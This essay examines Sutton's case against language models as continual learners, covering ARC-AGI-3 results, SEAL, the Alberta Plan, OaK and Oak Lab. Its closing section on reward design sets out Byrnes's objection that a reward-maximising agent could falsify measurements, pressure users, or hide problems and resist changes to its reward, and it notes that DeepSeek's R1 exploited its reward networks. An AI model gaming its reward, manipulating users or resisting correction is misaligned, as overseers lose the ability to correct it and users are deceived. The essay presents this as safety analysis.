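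$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is exactly 1 when $p$ is 0.5, and less for any other value. At a pass rate of 1%, it is about 0.08, because failure is nearly certain and tells the model almost nothing. The length of the episode doesn't appear in the formula. A model that writes 20,000 tokens and then fails gets no more information than one that writes 20. In pretraining, by contrast, a single token to which the network gave a probability of 0.2 carries 2.3 bits, almost 30 times as much as the average episode at a 1% pass rate.

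A little information can still have a large effect. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, so its rewards for correct answers carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photograph. Its score on the mathematics competition still rose about fivefold, because the pretrained network already contained most of what it needed. The network does not already contain a company's unwritten habits, and rewards are far too slow a way to teach them. For example, an employee who learned only from a pass-or-fail review every three months would take in at most four bits a year.

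Sutton answered, "We don't just learn from the reward." An agent also learns from everything it senses. A new employee who sits through a meeting finds out who makes the decisions, even if nobody praises or criticises them that day. In Sutton's design, this kind of knowledge goes into the transition model.

Patel had also asked about founders who wait ten years for a start-up to pay off. Sutton pointed to the value function, which helps a founder work out which decisions were good. But the founder still has to find out what customers want by watching and listening to them.

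Patel came to accept this account of animals. He concluded that the equivalent for a language model would be to train it on every token it observes, but said researchers he knows had told him that the most naive way of doing this doesn't work well. That is what one would expect from the evidence on forgetting. Patel and Sutton therefore agree that rewards alone are not enough. They still disagree about whether developers can get the rest of the information into a language model.

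### Learning from the current input

When Patel brought up in-context learning, Sutton replied that in a continual learner the information "just goes into the weights". Whether that difference matters depends on how much a model can do with fixed weights.

The games in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) are a good test of learning on the job. They come with no instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what the objects do, what the rules are and even what the aim is. The games use no language and need no outside knowledge. People can solve all of them, but in March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%.

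Each game has several levels that share some rules and add new ones, so a player has to remember what worked. According to *VISTA* (2026), the score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number taken by people playing for the first time. A level earns full credit if the system matches the human number, slightly more than full credit if it takes fewer actions, and less if it takes more, so a system that succeeds only after long trial and error scores low. An unfinished level earns nothing.

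OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the program that connects a model to the game and controls what the model can keep from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% on a different harness that also preserves its internal reasoning and condenses long histories. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and developed its own shorthand to track them.

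The model worked out the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people need, which is hard to reconcile with Sutton's claim that language models make no changes when something unexpected happens. A player can't do that without revising its beliefs, and the model's revisions count even though they took place in its input and notes.

The low scores earlier in the year also had several causes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that Sol did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and summarise old material. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first. The Decoder reports that the official test had discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, and that ARC Prize defended using the same standard conditions for all models. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote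 five of the games as short strings of text, as closely as the puzzles allowed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then cleared every level of all five without being given the rules. Part of the original difficulty was probably seeing the board and reasoning about space.

Astra also did much better when it could keep what it had already worked out, which helped it more with this kind of learning than thinking harder did. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% on the more generous harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored on the Standard harness at full effort.

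A job requires remembering much more. Someone who reads and hears 50,000 words a day takes in roughly 67,000 tokens, which would fill a model's million-token input in three working weeks. After that, the model has to summarise or search its notes, and it can lose a detail that nobody realised would matter. Fixed weights also prevent it from getting better at learning. Astra starts its hundredth game with the same weights as its first, while a person who has worked for several companies usually settles into the next one faster.

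Huang suggested that common skills could be stored in the weights and personal details in the context. Javed accepted that context has a place, but said that the weights still have to change. He gave the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, because their way of walking depends on it. Over two or three years, they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, as the brain adapts to losing something it had relied on for 20 years. A model can learn from a note that a client has moved to Berlin, but it is much less clear that notes could replace years of practice.

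### Models that fine-tune themselves

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel suggested letting a language model fine-tune itself whenever a problem was too large to fit in its input, using supervised fine-tuning as a tool the way it already uses a calculator or a search engine. Reinforcement learning would then reward it for teaching itself well. Patel said he didn't know how well this would work but would not be surprised if it more or less reproduced continual learning.

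The idea avoids the limit of one bit per episode because the model learns the content from the text it studies. The reward only has to indicate whether the model's way of studying was useful.

Adam Zweiger and colleagues built a similar system, called SEAL, in 2025. The model reads a passage and writes its own study material, such as a list of what follows from the passage. It then trains on that material and answers questions without seeing the passage again. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write material that leads to better answers. The model answered more questions correctly this way than when it trained on the original passage alone. But when it learned a series of passages one after another, its answers about the earlier ones got worse.

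*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of that interference. It argues that forgetting happens because the network drifts away from what it learned in pretraining, and that learning something new doesn't make it unavoidable. Mixing some of the pretraining text into the new training data greatly reduces forgetting. The model can generate substitute text itself, so developers don't need to keep the original. The same remedy worked for the gardener's model, where the old result had to stay in the data.

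The paper weakens Sutton's case for new algorithms because its method reduces forgetting in an ordinary network by changing only the data. However, most of the experiments used models with at most 46 million weights, and only one used a model with about a billion. The models also usually learned only one new task, whereas an employee learns something almost every day. The paper acknowledges that a long series of tasks could bring back other problems, including loss of plasticity. Generating the reminders also takes computation, and a model can only generate reminders of what it hasn't yet forgotten.

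### Updates from many users

Cursor updates its models on pooled data, which is safer than training on single examples because the oddities of individual users tend to cancel out. Losing those oddities is also a weakness for learning on the job, because a new employee has to learn them.

Javed objects on these grounds. He wants to teach his own version of a model something specific, and told Sequoia Capital that he doesn't want to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns. Suppose 70% of programmers prefer short comments in their code and 30% prefer long ones. A model that trains on everyone's choices and can't tell the users apart will learn to write short comments 70% of the time, which matches the users as a group but is irritating for each of them.

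The objection doesn't apply to knowledge that many users need. If a widely used software library changes, every programmer who uses it needs the same correction, and one user's discovery can help all the others. Pooled updates are a good way to spread such knowledge, and a model can still adjust to personal taste through its input. Pooled updates fail where the knowledge is local and too extensive or subtle for notes, such as how one hospital really runs its night shifts.

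Giving every user a separate network would be expensive, and the networks would then have to share what they learned. Sutton wants this kind of sharing, and told Patel that copies of an agent could learn different things and report back. He also warned that knowledge from outside could take over the mind that receives it. A company that merged its users' separate models would face a milder form of this danger, because one user's bad habits could spread to everyone.

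### What would count as learning on the job

A fair test of learning on the job would have a system work for one client for a year, with no data from other clients. At the end, it should still know what it learned in the first week and have the general skills it started with. The client could then change an important procedure, and the testers could compare how many corrections the system needed with how many it needed after a similar change in its first month. They would also need to test a second copy that had never worked for the client, to separate what the system learned from what it already knew.

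ARC-AGI-3 covers only the first hours of a year on the job, and the Vietnamese experiment measures only whether a model can still learn at the end. SEAL comes closer because it was tested on earlier lessons after learning later ones, but it did badly on those tests.

Sutton would probably add that the knowledge has to be in the weights, but the client would have little reason to care where it is stored. A system with fixed weights that passed the whole test using notes and a good way to search them would have learned the job in every way that affects the work. Sutton's requirement is better understood as a prediction that no such system will pass, because its notes will run out of room or fail to capture the skill.

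## Sutton's own design and the company built on it

Sutton thinks an agent should store what it learns on the job in its weights. He has a design for an agent that would work this way, and in 2026 he started a company to build it. His forecast that language models will be replaced depends on a design of this kind working. If nobody can build one, language models could still be the best approach available, even if they have every fault he finds in them.

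### The four parts of the agent

When Patel asked how a learner could capture all the information that reward leaves out, Sutton described an agent with four parts. Suppose a delivery robot comes to a closed gate. Perception combines the robot's camera images with its memory to form a state, its sense of where it is now. The policy chooses an action for that state, such as pushing the gate or turning round. The value function gives a number for how well things are going, which drops when the robot sees the gate. The transition model predicts what would happen if the robot pushed.

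*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) gives a fuller account. Perception, policy and value function run at every step, because the agent often has to act before it has found the best action. In the background, the agent plans by using the transition model to predict the results of various actions, judging those results with the value function, and improving the policy. Until planning finishes, the policy can choose a harmless action, much as a chess player waits until she is sure of her move.

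All four parts keep learning for as long as the agent runs. Sutton and colleagues call this temporal uniformity: the agent runs the same algorithms at every moment and has no special training period. They also give low priority to human-labelled training sets, because such data do not grow with computing power. They wrote this in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and about three years before the interview. Sutton had therefore already extended the bitter lesson from researchers' insights to data prepared by people, which makes the charge of irony look weaker.

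### One temporal-difference update

Suppose a chess program's value function puts its chance of winning at 0.5, and capturing a bishop raises the estimate to 0.7. With no reward yet and no discount for delay, the temporal-difference error $\delta$ is 0.2. The program moves its estimate for the earlier position only part of the way towards the later one, by a fraction called the learning rate. If that is 0.1, the new estimate is

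$$V(s) \leftarrow 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.52$$

The step is small because 0.7 is also a guess. If the opponent's reply shows that the capture was a trap, the next estimate might be 0.4. The error is then −0.3, and the program lowers its estimate for the position after the capture from 0.7 to 0.67. But if the capture keeps leading to positions worth 0.7, each further game moves the estimate for the earlier position a tenth of the remaining way to 0.7. After ten such games, it is about 0.63.

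The program can also keep an eligibility trace, a fading memory of recent positions, to credit the moves that set up the capture. If the trace keeps 90% of its strength from one move to the next, the estimate for the position one move earlier rises by 0.018, and the estimate for the position before that rises by about 0.016.

### How OaK forms abstractions

A transition model that predicts only a tenth of a second ahead is little help in planning a journey, since a five-hour trip contains 180,000 such steps. People plan in larger units, such as driving to the airport. Sutton wants an agent to discover these units itself, because which ones are useful depends on its environment.

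His design for this is the OaK architecture, short for "Options and Knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking until you reach a door. Sutton was already presenting OaK before he spoke to Patel, in a talk that Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes. In NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a later talk, he lists five steps that the agent repeats throughout its life:

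1. It constructs a feature, a quantity calculated from its state. One feature might be high whenever the agent is in a doorway.
2. It sets itself the subtask of reaching a state where that feature is high.
3. It learns an option that solves the subtask.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the option will end and how much reward it will collect on the way.
5. It plans with that model, treating the whole option as one step.

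The last four steps existed before OaK. In an experiment reported by Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated agent had to cross two rooms joined by a doorway. It received one point for reaching the goal, but lost a point for every step it took in an area between the start and the doorway. A reward also lost 1% of its value for each step of delay. The best route avoided the penalty area and took 18 moves, so it was worth

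$$0.99^{17} \approx 0.843$$

An agent whose subtask is simply to reach the doorway quickly will learn to walk through the penalties. Sutton and colleagues instead kept the original rewards and added a bonus for stopping in the doorway:

$$\text{bonus} = (\bar{w} - w)\,x$$

Here $x$ is the doorway feature, which is 1 in the doorway and 0 elsewhere. The weight $w$ is what the feature currently adds to the estimated value, and $\bar{w}$ is a more optimistic weight. The agent learned to go round the penalty area when $\bar{w}$ was 1, but took the shortest path when $\bar{w}$ was 100, because it then lost about one point for each step of delay, as much as for a step through the penalties.

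To plan, the agent considered each possible move or option $o$ from a state $x$ and calculated

$$\hat{r}(x, o) + \hat{v}(\hat{n}(x, o))$$

which is the reward it expected on the way plus the estimated value of where it would end up, adjusted for the delay. It then used the highest result to update its estimate for $x$. An option let it look across most of a room in one calculation. Planning was much faster with the option that avoided the penalties than with single moves alone. The shortest-path option made planning slower, perhaps because it was rarely part of a good route.

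The researchers repeated the test in four rooms, where a move went in the wrong direction a third of the time. Their options again made planning faster than three other kinds of options did. Planning with single moves eventually gave a slightly higher estimate for the start, but that may mean little, because many of the estimates were higher than any route could achieve.

These demonstrations were small. The researchers chose the doorways, so the agent didn't have to discover that doorways were useful. It had a separate feature for each square and learned its options, models and plans one after another, whereas OaK is meant to do everything at once. OaK would also keep checking what is useful. If an option's model never helped with planning, OaK would delete the option and try another feature.

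### The twelve-step plan

OaK is the eleventh of twelve steps in the Alberta Plan, which Sutton and colleagues described as a research plan for the next five to ten years.

| Steps | Aim |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Learn continually from examples, first with given features and then with features the learner creates |
| 3–6 | Extend this to predicting and controlling a continuing stream of experience |
| 7 and 9 | Plan for long-run average reward, and choose which situations to plan for |
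| 8 | Build a first complete agent, with a model of single steps |
| 10 | Add subtasks, options and models of the options |
| 11 | Build OaK, which keeps replacing the parts that prove useless |
| 12 | Use such an agent to increase the intelligence of a person or another agent |

The order of the steps is only a suggestion, and the last steps are the least definite. Sutton and colleagues think perception may be the least understood part of the agent, because nobody knows how it should learn to summarise the past in the way that best serves the other parts. They also think it is unclear how to plan effectively when the model is approximate and the world is partly random.

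Sutton told the Sequoia Capital podcast in 2026 that the second step, which he calls continual deep learning, is almost the most important because it unlocks everything else. Continual backpropagation belongs to this step. Four years into the plan, he still hoped to solve one of its early problems within the next couple of years.

### Learning a model and planning with it

Sutton also told Sequoia Capital that there are "no instances" in the field of a system that learns a model and then plans with it, though he acknowledged that someone might find a counterexample. He excludes AlphaGo because its designers gave it the rules.

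Taken literally, the claim is wrong. His own agent learned models of its options and planned with them, though only in a few small rooms. DreamerV3 learned a model of Minecraft and improved its policy by training inside it, which is planning as the Alberta Plan defines it. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions. His example was elite athletes, who divide what they do into very specific units, some of which they never name. DreamerV3 is not a counterexample to this version, because its model predicts one step at a time.

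Javed said that current systems totally lack the skill of forming new abstractions and planning with them. GPT-6 Astra is at least a partial exception. In ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, it invented a shorthand for the rules and used it to choose its moves, but it kept what it learned in its notes and reasoning rather than its weights.

Language models also start with an advantage over OaK, because human writing is full of abstractions that people have found useful. A model that has learned the word "airport" doesn't need to discover airports as a unit for planning. Javed's athletes show the limit of this advantage, since nobody can learn an unnamed abstraction from text. But an agent that had to discover every abstraction itself would spend a long time rediscovering ones that people could have given it.

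### Oak Lab

In 2023 Sutton partnered with John Carmack, a video-game developer who founded the AI company Keen Technologies. Taproot Edmonton's *Tech pioneers partner to create artificial general intelligence by 2030* (2023) reports that Carmack had raised US$20 million the year before. Sutton and Javed left Keen in 2026 to found Oak Lab, which is based in Toronto according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Sutton said Oak Lab shares Keen's belief in reinforcement learning but considers current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient".

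The company's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. If the agent used every weight ten times a second, it would have two trillionths of a joule for each use. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the goal is impossible with current technology, because just storing a trillion weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He expects it to become possible in five to ten years.

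Sutton supported this with a calculation. If computers become twice as efficient every 18 months, ten years bring an improvement of

$$2^{120/18} \approx 100$$

so an agent that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20 in ten years. He applied the factor of 100 to the whole range of five to ten years, but five years would bring only a factor of ten. To reach the goal that soon, Oak Lab would need an agent that could already run on 200 watts. Javed thinks the right algorithm could do better than 2,000 watts even now, but he gave no measurements.

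Oak Lab's first research post is about ignoring noise. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that the founders tested NetworkIDBD, which adapts Sutton's 1992 step-size algorithm to neural networks. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts all the weights after an error, even when the error is only noise. NetworkIDBD learned which signals were useful for prediction and found the real pattern where gradient descent failed. This is progress on a known problem, because the older algorithm was not ready for deep networks. But it belongs to the early steps of the Alberta Plan, and it doesn't show that an agent can form abstractions or compete with a language model.

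Neither The Next Web nor BetaKit reported how much money the company had raised. Sutton mentioned to his hosts at Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, that he had talked with them that day about investing. Javed plans to start with a very small team because he wants everyone to share the founders' view of the problem.

He also expects the new methods to perform worse than language models at first, and thinks the big laboratories are too committed to their products to accept that. A weak start would make Oak Lab hard for outsiders to judge, since a promising method and a bad one could both begin with poor results. A clearer sign of progress would be a small agent that kept improving over months without forgetting what it had learned, even if it was less capable than a language model.

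David Silver has made a related bet with his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, which also aims to build systems that learn from experience.

### Who decides the reward

Silver and Sutton described the wider programme in their 2025 paper "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They expect future agents to learn from one stream of experience that can last for years, whereas a chatbot mostly handles short, separate conversations. The agents would act through computers and machines as well as in words, and plan by predicting what will happen in the world. Their rewards would come from measured results instead of a person's opinion of an answer.

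Sutton told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary. A general theory of learning can leave it unspecified, but someone who builds an assistant has to choose one, and no simple measurement captures what its user wants. Silver and Sutton propose a network that combines many measurements into a reward and adjusts the combination in response to the user's feedback. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The agent would get frequent rewards from the measurements, and occasional comments from the user would keep those rewards close to what the user wants.

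Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies AI that learns in brain-like ways, replied in 2025 that this leaves the central technical problem unsolved. An agent that maximises a number has reason to raise it by any method that works. The fitness agent could falsify the step count or pressure the user into reporting satisfaction. The problem gets worse as the agent becomes more capable, because it can find more of these methods. Byrnes thinks that innate social drives are part of the reason most people don't behave this way, and that nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would do the same for a machine.

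In their paper, Silver and Sutton answer part of this by arguing that people can correct a bad reward function step by step as problems appear. For example, if an agent were maximising paperclip production, people could change its reward when they became concerned, long before it used up the Earth's resources. They also expect the time needed for real-world experiments to slow such agents down, though they don't claim that their approach guarantees safety.

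Byrnes's objection still applies to the correction. An agent that wants paperclips will get fewer of them if people change its reward, so it has a reason to hide the problem or prevent the change. Gradual correction therefore works only if people notice the problem while the agent is too weak to resist. Early failures may well be obvious, but an agent that learns continually can become more capable after its developers last checked it.

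Language models trained with rewards have the same problem, as DeepSeek found when R1 began to exploit its reward networks. But these models begin with a vast record of what people want and object to. An agent that learned only from its own experience would have to find this out by making mistakes with real people.

### What changed after the interview

In 2026, Sutton told Sequoia Capital that fluent language is up to a quarter of intelligence and that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". He said he seems to care only about learning because everyone else talks as if enough knowledge made learning unnecessary. These remarks are consistent with the earlier interview, where he had already conceded as much in principle.

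Javed conceded more, since his only big objection to pretraining is that learning stops afterward. He also wants agents to learn from human culture as part of their experience. If a company pretrained a new network on human text with an algorithm that let it keep learning safely, Javed would have little objection.

According to The Decoder, Sutton argued in June 2026 that generative AI is good at imitation but can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs. This is close to his earlier argument about ground truth. In his own design, a value function does this evaluation. Language models often have to rely on a checker outside the model, and DeepSeek found it hard to train a value function for partly written solutions. Sutton's criticism is therefore strongest where no checker exists, and weaker for a coding agent, which can write a test, run it and reject its own program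 when the test fails.

### When human-level AI might arrive

Despite his low opinion of language models, Sutton doesn't expect a long wait for human-level AI. In 2022 he put the chance of an AI "not unlike human beings" by 2030 at about one in four, according to Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022). He thought the chance would rise sharply with each later year as computing became cheaper. In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that a single mind with knowledge ranging from tiny movements to air travel was "within reach". The 20-watt goal implies a date between 2031 and 2036, but it is not a forecast of human-level AI, which could arrive earlier in a machine that uses far more power.

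This separates him from Gary Marcus, who cited Sutton's agreement as one reason to think that such AI is not imminent. Sutton objects to language models as the route to it. If he is right, recent progress in language models is a poor guide to when it will arrive. That would depend mainly on when someone solves continual learning and the discovery of abstractions, which could happen within a few years, as he hopes, or take decades.

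In the spoken version of his reflections on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said he expects language models to reach artificial general intelligence first. He thinks the systems they then build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision. In that case, language models would contribute to their successors by doing the research, even if the successors didn't use the language models' weights or training text.

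In the interview, Patel asked whether millions of AI researchers might improve on the first human-level system by adding specialised solutions. Sutton replied "Then we're done", and asked why anyone would use other agents' expertise to teach a system when learning from experience had worked so well. But AI researchers could improve a system without teaching it what they know, by designing a better learning algorithm and letting the new system learn for itself, as the people who built AlphaZero did.
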